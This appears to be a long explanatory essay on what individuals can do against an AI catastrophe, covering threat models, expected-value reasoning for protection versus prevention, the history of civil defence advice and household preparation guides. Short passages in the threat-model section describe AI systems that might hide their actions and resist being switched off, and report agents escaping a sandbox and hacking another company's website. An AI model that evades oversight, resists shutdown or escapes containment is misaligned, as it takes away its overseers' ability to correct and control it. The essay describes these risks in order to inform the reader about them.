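# What individuals can do against an AI catastrophe

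## What individual action against an AI catastrophe could mean

Individual guidance is advice to private people about what they should do in the face of a large danger. Governments issued a great deal of it in the twentieth century, first about air raids and then nuclear war. In the past few years, researchers, charities and bloggers have begun to offer it about artificial intelligence (AI), because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps soon. The subject reached a wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over what he considered irresponsible development, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) described a friend, an arts reporter, asking her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Coxon had appealed mainly to other AI researchers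 and had not answered that question.

People disagree about what individuals can do against an AI catastrophe. Some advise storing supplies at home, some changing careers, and some writing to politicians, while others think all such advice is a waste of time or worse. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they have different catastrophes in mind, and advice that is sensible for one can be worthless in another.

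### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The most discussed danger is that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. AI that can do AI research would help build better AI, which would be even better at the research, and this loop might run quickly.

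Such a system need not have the goals its makers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The error was harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a goal as far from the intended one might hide what it was doing and resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

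According to the same experts, a serious loss of control requires three things at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability. Later events weaken that judgement a little. By September 2026, Forlini could cite AI agents at the company OpenAI that had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of another AI company, Hugging Face. This is still far from a system that nobody can bring back under control. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is and whether it could lead to human extinction. Some find these outcomes plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous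 behaviour in time.

Someone with bad intentions could cause a catastrophe using an AI that does what it is told. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recall Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with a poisonous liquid killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people now have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number many times over. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Such candidates would still have to be made into weapons, and the *International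 AI Safety Report* says it is hard to assess how much practical obstacles still hold people back. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to their new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop weapons.

AI could also make war between states more likely, or worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of a conflict between great powers. A state that sees its rival about to pull ahead permanently has a motive to act first. And if armed forces hand over more of their weapons and cyber operations to automated systems, an accident could escalate before any human could step in.

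The systems daily life depends on, such as electricity, payments and communications, are also at risk because they run on software, which has vulnerabilities. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real programs. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI, but so do defenders, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), misuse and threats to critical systems already show up in real incidents, whereas the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

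### Extinction, survivable disasters and economic upheaval

For someone deciding what to do, whether anyone would survive a catastrophe matters more than what causes it. An extinction scenario is one in which AI leads to everyone's death. A survivable disaster is a severe AI-related event, such as a long failure of services, that most people could live through. The same cause can lead to either. An engineered pathogen might kill one person in a hundred or nearly everyone, and people might regain control of an AI system after losing it. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* (Norman, 2026) lists as survivable a rogue AI system that wreaks havoc on the internet until people contain it, a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, large-scale riots and an international conflict over AI.

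One outcome fits neither description well. A small group that controls powerful AI might seize power and keep it permanently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside class a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Most people might survive it, but stored food would not protect them from tyranny, so for private preparation it is more like extinction than a power cut.

Economic upheaval is a separate matter. AI may put many people out of work, and economists disagree about whether new jobs would make up for the losses. 80,000 Hours treats mass unemployment as a serious possibility but thinks that focusing on it misses a bigger story. Keeping the two apart is also practical, because losing a job can ruin a person but leaves courts, hospitals and tax offices standing, and governments can respond with benefits or retraining. The relevant guidance is ordinary advice about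 work and savings, which people can revise as they go. The two still overlap, since enough unemployment could cause the riots on Norman's list.

### Protective and preventive action

A person can take protective or preventive action against a catastrophe. Protective action, such as buying a mask, is meant to reduce how much the person suffers if it happens. Preventive action, such as joining a campaign for stricter laws, is meant to make it less likely. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, calculates risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. Prevention reduces the probability of the hazard, and protection reduces the vulnerability. Benthall is impatient with talk of extinction, complaining that "AI" is too loose a name for a hazard and that counting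 every life lost between now and the death of the sun makes the exposure enormous.

The worth of a protective action is an expected value, that is, the sum of its possible outcomes with each multiplied by its probability:

*value of a protective action = p × q × L − c*

Here *p* is the chance of the event, *q* the chance that the measure works if the event comes, *L* the loss the person avoids if it works, and *c* the cost. Norman prices a reusable respirator with filters at roughly £20 to £40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its owner faces a 1 in 100 chance of a severe pandemic while the mask is still good, that the mask has a 1 in 10 chance of saving her from infection, and that she would pay £100,000 to avoid infection. The mask is then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × £100,000 = £100 to her, so buying it makes sense at £40, with an expected net benefit of £60, but not at £150.

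In an extinction scenario *q* is zero, because by definition nothing anyone has bought works. The product is then zero, however likely or terrible the event, and only the cost remains. Greater fear of extinction is therefore no reason to store water. If life goes on much as before, there is no loss to avoid and *L* is zero. That leaves what Norman calls the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but preparation still helps. If one purchase would help in several disasters, the products for each disaster add up, but the buyer pays only once. This supports his rule that people should prefer measures that are cheap, broadly useful and independent of any exact prediction.

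For prevention the sum is different:

*value of a preventive action = Δp × S − c*

*Δp* is the amount by which the action lowers the chance of the event, and *S* is what is at stake. *Δp* measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens when a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. It is nearly always tiny, but the stakes include everyone. An action that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save, on average, eight of the world's eight billion people. It would also raise the person's own chance of survival by one in a billion, which hardly justifies even a small effort. Preventive action therefore makes sense mostly to people who give weight to the lives of others, whereas protective action can appeal to self-interest.

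Occasionally one person makes a very large difference. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recount how the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But Arkhipov commanded the flotilla, and he was aboard that submarine by luck. Private individuals hold no such post, so any effect they have must come from acting in large numbers, from their money or from changing jobs.

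The preventive sum depends on *Δp*, but nobody can measure a change in probability of one in a billion. Even its direction may be in doubt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Its advice page, *Take Action*, warns that partisan polarisation over AI would probably be very bad, and that the way individuals talk can affect how the debate turns out. A clumsy campaigner may therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Benthall's complaint about exposure also applies. If *S* includes everyone who might ever live, almost any guess at *Δp* above zero will justify almost any sacrifice, which makes the sum a weak argument. It would be more useful to have evidence about *Δp*, such as whether letters change votes or whether extra researchers find anything.

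### Useful, harmful or empty

Guidance is useful if following it improves someone's prospects without requiring unreasonable effort or expense. It is harmful if it raises the danger or takes the place of something better, and empty if it changes nothing.

The comparison in each case is with what people would have done without the advice, so telling them to lock a door they already lock achieves nothing, even if the advice is sound. The "someone" whose prospects improve need not be the person who follows the advice. Displacement often takes the form of crowding out, in which one action or policy reduces people's support for another. A family might fill a cupboard with supplies, feel the problem was dealt with and lose interest in prevention. Norman seems aware of this risk and suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then returning to prevention, but whether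 people do return to it needs to be checked. Fear also counts, as a harm to those who feel it.

A verdict also belongs to a piece of advice and a kind of event together. "Buy a respirator" may be useful in a pandemic and empty against a hostile superintelligence. It could even be useful to the buyer and harmful to everyone else, if enough buyers stopped caring about prevention. With that in mind, five positions divide the field:

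1. People should prepare their own households, because cheap supplies, a good mask and better passwords would help in the disasters that Norman thinks survivable.
2. People should give their careers or money to the problem, because an extra person achieves most where a problem is big, solvable and neglected, as Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, argues.
3. People should press politicians, who dread the blame for a disaster they had warning of, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*.
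4. Such advice does harm, because it spreads fear and leads to bad policy or draws effort away from better things.
5. Such advice changes nothing, because a few companies and governments will decide the outcome and no private person can alter it or hide from it.

Few people hold any of these views in pure form. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, comes close to the fourth when she accuses Coxon of "fomenting fear" and predicts "terrible policy" as a result. But she was criticizing a warning that gave the public hardly any instructions, so her charge applies to guidance for individuals only by extension. The AI researcher David Krueger seems to hold the fifth when he writes, in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But he is arguing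 for an international ban on more powerful AI, which puts him nearer to the campaigners.

### Civil defence as a precedent

Civil defence means measures, including public advice, to protect civilians from attack or disaster. It is a closer precedent for guidance about AI than any other, including earthquake advice, because people could try to prevent nuclear war as well as survive it, while nobody can prevent an earthquake. People therefore argued, as they do about AI, over whether preparing for nuclear war helped, did harm or was beside the point. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) calls for stronger civil defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and for a public that prepares for emergencies. The research organisation RAND also looks to civil defence, and to American preparations after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for ways in which individuals,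 firms and governments might build resilience to AI risks.

The precedent has limits, two of them serious. Nuclear weapons had known physical effects. Engineers could work out the blast, heat and radiation at a given distance, and how far a given thickness of earth would reduce them, so they could at least calculate *q* for a shelter. AI has no characteristic effect of that kind. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* criticises attempts to equate AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because the comparison is misleadingly simple and invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Where an AI disaster takes a familiar form, such as a pandemic or a power cut, existing knowledge about masks and stored water still applies, but for other forms *q* is a guess.

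The other difference is who wrote the advice. Governments wrote the civil defence leaflets, and a government can deliver a leaflet to every home, build shelters and sound a siren. Most of the guidance about AI comes from volunteers and charities, who can do none of this. But Wiblin and MIRI advise people to campaign against government policy, which a government is unlikely to do, so we can learn much more from civil defence about protective action than about preventive action.

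## What governments told citizens to do, from air raids to today

### Air raids and the refuge room

Britain's advice to households about bombing grew out of an estimate that proved about ten times too high. Just over 100 air raids in 1917 and 1918 had killed some 1,500 people. *British Civil Defence Policy in Response to the Threat of Nuclear Attack* (Arnold, 2014) recounts that officials in the early 1930s expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in a future war and injure 1.2 million. Bombing killed roughly 60,000 civilians in Britain between 1939 and 1945. The officials had very little evidence, and the Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, admitted to Parliament in 1937 that he had "never found a more baffling problem of defence".

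The Air Raid Precautions Act of 1937 required local authorities to make schemes for reducing the effects of an attack. The authorities were responsible for wardens, sirens, evacuation and public shelters, while householders had to prepare their own homes. The government first wanted them to set up a "refuge room" that would keep out poison gas, which many people expected bombers to drop on cities. *Booklet About Air Raids*, a newspaper report from October 1936, describes a booklet that the Home Office was about to distribute in millions. According to the booklet, five people could spend 12 hours in a sealed room ten feet square. They would need brown paper, rags, string, a hammer and nails, as well as airtight food containers, a washstand and a screen for privacy. By April 1938, booklets on air raids were arriving with the electricity bill and householders could inspect a model refuge room,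 according to the New Zealand Herald's *Air Raid Precautions* (1938). The Home Office's booklet *The protection of your home against air raids* (1938) added instructions for darkening the house and storing first aid supplies.

Britain was never attacked with gas, but the refuge room remained useful because, once strengthened, it gave some protection from blast and flying splinters. The Ministry of Home Security's *For your family's safety get this book* (1940) assured people that a well-prepared refuge room could make an ordinary house "almost as safe" as a purpose-built shelter, and warned that neglecting the precautions was "at your peril". The book of instructions cost threepence at any post office. Wartime advice was often homely. A full bookcase in front of a window would stop splinters, and a coal cellar made a good refuge if the family took the trouble to make it comfortable.

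The British government also issued gas masks to almost the whole population. From 1939 it distributed Anderson shelters, which were free to poorer households. These were corrugated steel huts that families half buried in their gardens. The Morrison shelter, a steel table with mesh sides that a family could sleep under indoors, followed in 1941 for people without gardens. Critics, among them the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, thought the state was leaving far too much to the householder. His book *ARP* (1938) called for a national movement to force the government to protect people properly.

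### *Duck and Cover* and the fallout shelter

The atomic bomb made the pre-war estimates look low. In a 1949 parliamentary debate quoted by Arnold, a Labour member cited a government committee's finding that a single bomb could kill at least 50,000 people and destroy 400,000 houses. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the United States, which had never had to fear bombing on this scale, now had to tell its citizens what to do.

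President Harry Truman gave the job to a new agency, the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA). *How 'Duck-and-Cover' Drills Channeled America's Cold War Anxiety* (Pruitt, 2019) describes how the agency hired a New York advertising firm in 1951 to make a film for schools, *Duck and Cover*. In the film, a cartoon turtle named Bert drops to the ground at an explosion and retreats into his shell. Children learned to do the same by getting under a desk or close to a wall and covering their faces and the backs of their necks. They were told to ask an adult if they were outdoors and did not know where to go, and always to obey civil defence workers. The film presented the atomic bomb as one more danger that a sensible child could guard against, like fires, car accidents and bad sunburn. Its makers wanted to warn children without frightening them, at a time when most Americans knew little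 about what an atomic explosion did.

The reasoning behind the film was better than it looks, though people have laughed at it ever since. The flash of an explosion arrives at once, but the blast takes roughly five seconds to travel a mile, so a child a few miles away has time to get down before the blast breaks the windows. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Pruitt interviewed, says the drill was meant for a bomb that goes off some distance away, and concedes that a desk is no use against one directly overhead. He thinks the drill might have helped against the Soviet arsenal of the time, which had only a few bombs of about the kind used in the Second World War.

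The threat changed within a few years. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's power:

*R₂ = R₁ × (W₂ / W₁)^⅓*

Here *W* is the power of each bomb and *R* the distance. If a Hiroshima-type bomb wrecks houses out to about a mile, one a thousand times as powerful wrecks them out to about ten miles, over an area a hundred times as large. The larger bomb would destroy many of the places where ducking would have helped against the smaller one. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb equal to some 50 million tons of TNT, more than three thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

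Hydrogen bombs also made fallout a far bigger problem. Fallout is the dust that an explosion near the ground sucks up, makes radioactive and drops downwind. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated islanders about a hundred miles away, so even people far from any target might need shelter. For a time the FCDA relied on evacuation. It expected radar to detect Soviet bombers hours before they arrived, which might be long enough to empty a city by road. But evacuees could drive straight into the fallout, and a missile from the Soviet Union could reach America in about half an hour. By the end of the 1950s, officials were telling families to build fallout shelters at home. In 1959 they published plans for several types. The simplest was a concrete-block room in the corner of a basement, where a family could stay for up to two weeks.

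President John F. Kennedy turned this advice into a national campaign in 1961. In a televised speech on July 25, during a crisis over Berlin, he told Americans that families who escaped the blast and fire could still live if they had warning and a shelter to go to. He asked Congress for money to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings, and promised to tell every citizen what to do at home. In September, *Life* magazine printed shelter plans with a letter from Kennedy and announced on its cover that 97 out of 100 people could be saved.

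A fallout shelter works by putting heavy material between people and the radioactive dust. A person in a shelter with a protection factor of 40 receives a fortieth of the outdoor dose. Such a shelter will not withstand a nearby hydrogen bomb, so the campaign was most useful to people in suburbs and small towns, especially homeowners with a basement and some money to spare. People in city apartments had to hope for a place in a public shelter. Kennedy's officials soon shifted their emphasis to communal shelters, and when their booklet *Fallout Protection* appeared at the end of the year, they left copies at post offices instead of mailing one to every home. Few families ever built a shelter.

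### From the 1963 booklet to *Protect and Survive*

The Strath Report, a secret British inquiry of 1955, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would kill about 12 million people in Britain. Two years later, the government publicly admitted in its defence white paper that it could not adequately protect the population, and based its policy on deterring an attack. According to Arnold, the white paper made little case for civil defence, and critics used this against governments until the end of the Cold War.

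Ministers nevertheless thought they had to tell people something. In 1963 the Home Office published *Advising the Householder on Protection against Nuclear Attack*, a booklet on surviving fallout for people who had lived through the blast and fire. It recommended a home-made shelter inside the house. Five years later, Harold Wilson's Labour government, which was short of money, wound down most of the civil defence organisation. A Conservative government revived civil defence in 1972 but spent little on it, and its policy became known as "no evacuation, no shelter". The state would neither move people to safer places nor build shelters for them, so it could offer only advice on staying at home.

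In the 1970s, British Home Office officials wrote *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on surviving a nuclear attack. They planned to hold it back until war seemed close, then send a copy to every household and repeat the advice on television and radio. But in January 1980 *The Times* drew attention to the booklet in a series of articles on civil defence, and the government put it on sale that May. People therefore read it in peacetime, rather than in the last days before a war, when they would have had an obvious reason to follow its advice.

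Its first instruction was to stay at home. Local authorities would not give food or accommodation to people who had moved in from elsewhere, unless they had a home or relatives to go to, and might use the houses they had left empty. Families should then choose a "fall-out room" as far as possible from the roof and outside walls, block its windows, and thicken its walls and ceiling with dense material such as bricks, earth, books or furniture. Residents of tall blocks should keep off the top two floors. Bungalows gave little protection, so their occupants should arrange to shelter with someone nearby if they could. People in caravans should ask the local authority for advice.

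Inside this room the family would build an "inner refuge" for the first two days and nights, when the radiation would be worst. The Home Office suggested three designs. One was a lean-to of doors taken off their hinges, propped against an inner wall and weighed down with bags of earth or sand. The others were a large table surrounded by heavy furniture and the cupboard under the stairs with sandbags on the steps above it.

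The stores had to last a fortnight. Each person needed two pints of drinking water a day, or three and a half gallons in all, and the Home Office advised keeping twice that to allow for washing. A family of four therefore needed 28 gallons (about 127 litres) in sealed containers. They also needed food they could eat cold, a tin opener, warm clothes and a portable radio, preferably two, since the radio would be their only link with the outside world. Buckets with improvised seats would replace the lavatory. To protect the rest of the house from the heat flash, the family should take down net curtains, clear old newspapers from the attic and coat the windows with pale emulsion paint. The paint would reflect much of the heat, even if the blast then broke the glass.

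The Home Office wanted people to stay in the refuge for at least 48 hours, and in the room around it for up to 14 days, because of how fallout decays. Its radiation falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A common rule of thumb is that the radiation drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven. By that rule, it is down to a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days (about 7 × 7 hours) and a thousandth after two weeks (about 7 × 7 × 7 hours). But a thousandth of a very high level may still be dangerous, so the Home Office told people not to go outside until they heard on the radio that it was safe. Even then, it wanted people over thirty to run the first errands where possible.

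The Home Office told readers that if someone died in the fall-out room, they should move the body to another room, cover it and label it. If the radio had given no instructions after five days, they should bury the body temporarily as soon as it was safe to go out, and mark the spot. The Home Office also acknowledged the limits of its advice, warning that everything within a certain distance of an explosion would be totally destroyed and that nowhere in the United Kingdom was safe.

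The advice was practical only if a crisis built up over days or weeks. The booklet would have to be printed, delivered and read before anyone started, and sandbagging a staircase takes hours. A missile attack might come with four minutes' warning, enough time to turn off the gas and get to an existing refuge, but not to build one.

Much of the advice was familiar. *Domestic Nuclear Shelters*, a companion guide for people who wanted something sturdier, included a model that was essentially the Morrison shelter of 1941, a steel table. The government had handed out those tables, but by 1980 it was selling instructions instead. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the lean-to with a children's den made from a sofa and calls the campaign a government communications exercise that went wrong. Peace campaigners used it to their advantage. By 1986, as relations with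 the Soviet Union improved, civil defence was turning into planning for civil emergencies in general.

### Switzerland builds the shelters

Under laws of the early 1960s, Switzerland required anyone building a new house to include a shelter or, where that was impractical, pay towards a communal one. A typical private shelter is a basement room with thick reinforced concrete walls, a heavy armoured door and a filtered ventilator that people can turn by hand if the power fails. In peacetime, families use it to store wine, skis and old furniture.

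Switzerland's 1971 federal plan called for a shelter place for every inhabitant, a target the country reached some decades later. It now has around nine million places, slightly more than one per resident. Swiss planners rejected mass evacuation because a small country has nowhere safe to send its people. They also doubted that a warning would arrive in time, so they wanted people to move into nearby shelters in stages as a crisis grew. Protection was a natural policy for a neutral country, which could do little to stop others from fighting a nuclear war and might receive their fallout anyway.

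The Swiss government also sent out advice. In 1969 every household received a small red book on civil defence, which annoyed many readers by treating pacifists and left-wing intellectuals as possible helpers of the enemy. But tenants in the same building had much the same concrete overhead whether or not they had read it, because building regulations required the protection to be included when the house was built. This also spread the cost over decades of ordinary construction. In Britain, by contrast, the chance that the protection would work depended on each family's carpentry and how much time it had.

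### From war to all hazards

Even before the Cold War ended, American officials were making nuclear advice part of general emergency advice. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), founded in 1979, dealt with floods and hurricanes as well as war. The foreword to FEMA's *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985) describes the agency's main task as protecting lives and property from disasters and emergencies, without singling out attack. Planning for different emergencies together became known as the all-hazards approach. It is based on the observation that different disasters cut off the same few things, chiefly water, power, food and information, so one set of supplies is useful in many of them.

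Governments kept returning to old ideas. In February 2003, when Americans were worried about terrorism, the Department of Homeland Security suggested keeping plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room against a chemical attack, much as the British had once recommended brown paper. In 2004, the British government posted a booklet about emergencies to every home.

Governments in northern Europe were the first to bring war back into their advice to households. Four years after Russia annexed Crimea, the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) sent every household *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2018), whose title means "If crisis or war comes". It covered false information, terrorist attacks, air-raid shelters and what to do if a foreign power attacked Sweden. The agency rewrote it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Sweden's entry into NATO. MSB's press release *Snart landar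 broschyren Om krisen eller kriget kommer* (2024) announced that 5.2 million copies would go out over two weeks from November 18, and described the new version as the fifth such brochure since the Second World War.

Sweden asks more of its citizens than most countries do. "To resist these threats, we must stand united," MSB (2024) told them, naming terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation. It added that everyone must help defend the country if it is attacked. Household supplies therefore serve a military purpose as well as a private one, since a population that can feed itself for a week leaves the state freer to fight. The brochure also includes a chapter on "psychological defence". According to Euronews (2024), Swedes are told to share only information from reliable sources, because foreign campaigns try to provoke strong emotions with lies and with true stories taken out of context.

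In March 2025 the European Commission's preparedness strategy urged member states to ensure that households could manage alone for at least 72 hours. Several national guides use the same period. The Czech guide is called *72 Hours*, and Expats.cz's *What to do in a crisis* reports that it borrows from Finland and includes items such as power banks, cash and copies of important documents. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *Publication on population preparedness* (2026) covers food, first aid and disinformation in case of war or crisis, and the Slovak Ministry of the Interior's *Information brochure on population preparedness* (2026) explains what to do when a warning signal sounds. Interschutz's *Crisis guide fundamentally revised* reports that Germany's federal civil protection office has also revised its crisis guide, keeping the older advice on power cuts and floods.

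Ireland, which is not in NATO, followed with its own booklet in September 2026. Leitrim County Council's *Be Emergency Ready Toolkit Lauched* (2026) announced that the post office would deliver about 2.2 million copies over three weeks from September 21. In the booklet, the government tells readers that some preparation is better than none, and asks them to be aware, make a plan and stay connected. The tone is much milder than Sweden's. Kilkenny County Council's *Be Emergency Ready* lists hazards beginning with severe weather and flooding and ending with cyber incidents and "other unexpected events".

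The British campaign, Be Ready, followed on October 22. *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food* (Midlane, 2026) reports that an official had told the *Financial Times* that summer that it "won't be anything like 'duck and cover'". The opposition Conservatives had been planning a pamphlet for every home on the Danish model, according to PoliticsHome's *Tories Draw Up Plans To Give Every Household Civilian Emergency Pamphlet* (2026). The government chose instead a website with a downloadable checklist, three years of publicity and help from more than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations.

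The checklist is less demanding than the one in *Protect and Survive*, though some items are identical. Expats.cz lists a battery radio among the Czech supplies, and the British list includes a battery or wind-up one. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) also mentions three days' worth of bottled water and long-lasting food, sleeping bags, spare batteries, and banknotes and coins in case card payments fail. The Defence Minister, Wes Streeting, wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed". In the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, gave the main argument for the three days, which is that if people who can look after themselves do so, the emergency services can go first to those who cannot. The Cabinet Office also asks people who may need extra help in a power or water failure to join a free register that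 the utility companies use.

Be Ready assumes that help will come, but late, whereas *Protect and Survive*, in 1980, was for people who might get no help for weeks. The newer advice is also much easier to follow, but people may still not follow it. In *Action stations*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Driscoll (2026) recalls buying batteries, candles and a camping light when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022. Then his attention drifted, and he never stocked food or water.

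### AI in the household advice of 2026

During the week of the British launch, Gulf Times reported that AI had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites, and that governments and companies had taken sites offline as a result. *The British government's warning* (John, 2026), an article on the news site Odnako, reports that Streeting told a BBC audience that cyber incidents would become more frequent and explicitly mentioned AI development as a risk. If this account is right, a minister promoting household supplies cited AI as one reason to have them.

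The campaign itself is less explicit. Its front page, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), mentions emergencies "from severe weather to cyber attacks" but not AI, and the Cabinet Office's announcement focuses on storms and wildfires. The Irish and Swedish lists of dangers include cyberattacks but don't specify who or what might carry them out. The omission is reasonable under an all-hazards approach, because a family whose bank card has stopped working needs cash whether or not the attacker used AI.

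When official household advice mentions AI, it seems to be as a source of forgeries. For example, a preparedness sheet from the US state of Indiana explains how to tell whether AI has generated or altered a photo or video, and gives tips on checking dates and sources before sharing a story. Apparently no national government has yet told households how to prepare for a catastrophe caused by AI.

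## The case for preparing one's own household

Without official advice about AI, private writers have produced their own. Norman wrote his guide in July 2026 because someone had asked him how to prepare for AI going really wrong. He is dismissive of "preppers", whose hobby seems to him more an aesthetic than a calculated choice. He recommends owning a respirator that fits, securing online accounts, and keeping enough food, water and medicine to manage for one or two weeks without normal services. He sets a limit of about a week and a few hundred pounds for all of these preparations.

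The main strength of this list is that hardly anyone has to change their mind about AI to accept it. A person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still catch a virus, lose money to a fraudster or sit through a long power cut, and the British government already asks households to keep three days of much the same supplies. Norman warns that respirators could sell out quickly in a severe pandemic, which is a good reason to buy them early. A family that buys them before a pandemic pays the normal price and doesn't compete with hospitals for the last ones.

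### Masks, stores and passwords

The respirator Norman has in mind is a rubber half-mask with replaceable filters, the kind painters wear. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defence against catastrophic pandemics, compares masks by protection factor, which means the same for a mask as for a fallout shelter. A surgical mask has a factor below 10, a disposable N95 mask 10 to 100, and a reusable half-mask 100 to more than 1,000. The half-mask costs $20 to $80, runs for six months on one set of filters and lasts over ten years in storage. A respirator with a powered fan, the next step up, costs at least $600.

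These factors hold only while the mask is on and sealed. If *F* is the protection factor and *f* the share of the exposure during which the wearer has the mask on properly, then:

*dose breathed in, as a share of the unprotected dose = f / F + (1 − f)*

Someone who wears a mask with a protection factor of 100 for 90% of the time still breathes in about 11% of the dose (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109), so the effective factor is only about nine. This is why Norman tells buyers to learn how to check the seal, to shave, and to buy the right size for each person in the household. The household guide *Personal Pandemic Preparedness* puts a full set of protective equipment at $120 to $180 a person, so a family of four could spend most of Norman's budget on protective equipment alone.

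In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) examine how to withstand several kinds of engineered pathogen. Against a lethal disease that spreads fast from person to person, they recommend that the government stockpile reusable respirators for vital workers. According to *The Four Pillars*, protecting 12 to 45 million such workers would probably be enough to keep American power stations, water systems and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home. Stored food may therefore help most families more than masks, because it spares them trips outside. But Patel and colleagues also consider a pathogen that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms, so nobody would know when to put a mask on. For that case they recommend large-scale genetic sequencing of airport wastewater and nasal swabs, which no household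 can buy.

Account security is useful even if no catastrophe ever comes. A password manager lets people use a different password for every account, so a thief who steals one from a shop cannot use it at the bank. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, preferably from an app or a small hardware key. AI can imitate a relative's voice, so Norman wants families to agree not to send money or sensitive information in response to an urgent message until they have checked through another channel, for example by calling back on a number they already had. He also recommends keeping at least one backup offline, where an attacker who gets into the computer cannot reach it. These habits protect a family's own accounts but not the bank or the payment network, so the family will still need cash if that network fails.

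### Life plans

Other guides focus more on money and major life decisions. Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at more than 50%, and before 2037 at more than 80%. He thinks the future will probably go either very well, making people so much richer that money saved today will add little to their lives, or very badly, in which case they may be dead. He therefore recommends taking the family trip to Italy now.

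He also advises them to give up motorcycles. A 35-year-old rider normally risks losing about 45 years of life, but AI-driven medicine might greatly increase that number. This advice is more consistent with the Italian trip than it seems, because someone who saw an even chance of dying within ten years and of living another 150 would still have 80 years to lose on average, nearly twice the usual figure. Levin points out that accidents, suicide and homicide make up about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44, so young people can considerably reduce their risk by driving sober and looking after their mental health.

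Norman agrees with about half of Levin's list, including the trip, safer habits, offline backups and more time with elderly relatives. He disagrees most with the advice not to rush into having children, which Levin bases on a forecast that fertility medicine will make childbearing in one's forties routine in the 2030s. If the medicine is late, a couple who waited cannot get those years back. The advice breaks Norman's rule that preparation should not depend on predicting exactly what will happen. Levin's suggestion that patients should often avoid risky treatments now, because cures are coming, has the same weakness.

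The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes furthest in looking for choices that make sense whether or not AI transforms the world. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he thinks that AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if it came reasonably soon, yet his main advice is that "Normal Life is Worth Living". People who live as though there were no tomorrow enjoy it for a week or a month, he argues, and then it feels empty. Meanwhile their debts and neglected plans pile up, and even the shortest forecasts leave enough time for them to suffer the consequences. He would bring a few long-held ambitions forward, but otherwise have children, keep healthy and go on saving. He repeats a story that RAND's nuclear strategists paid nothing into their pensions because they thought a war would kill them first. He does not find their view so crazy, given the Cold War's close calls, but there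 was no nuclear war, and anyone who lived to retire would have needed the money.

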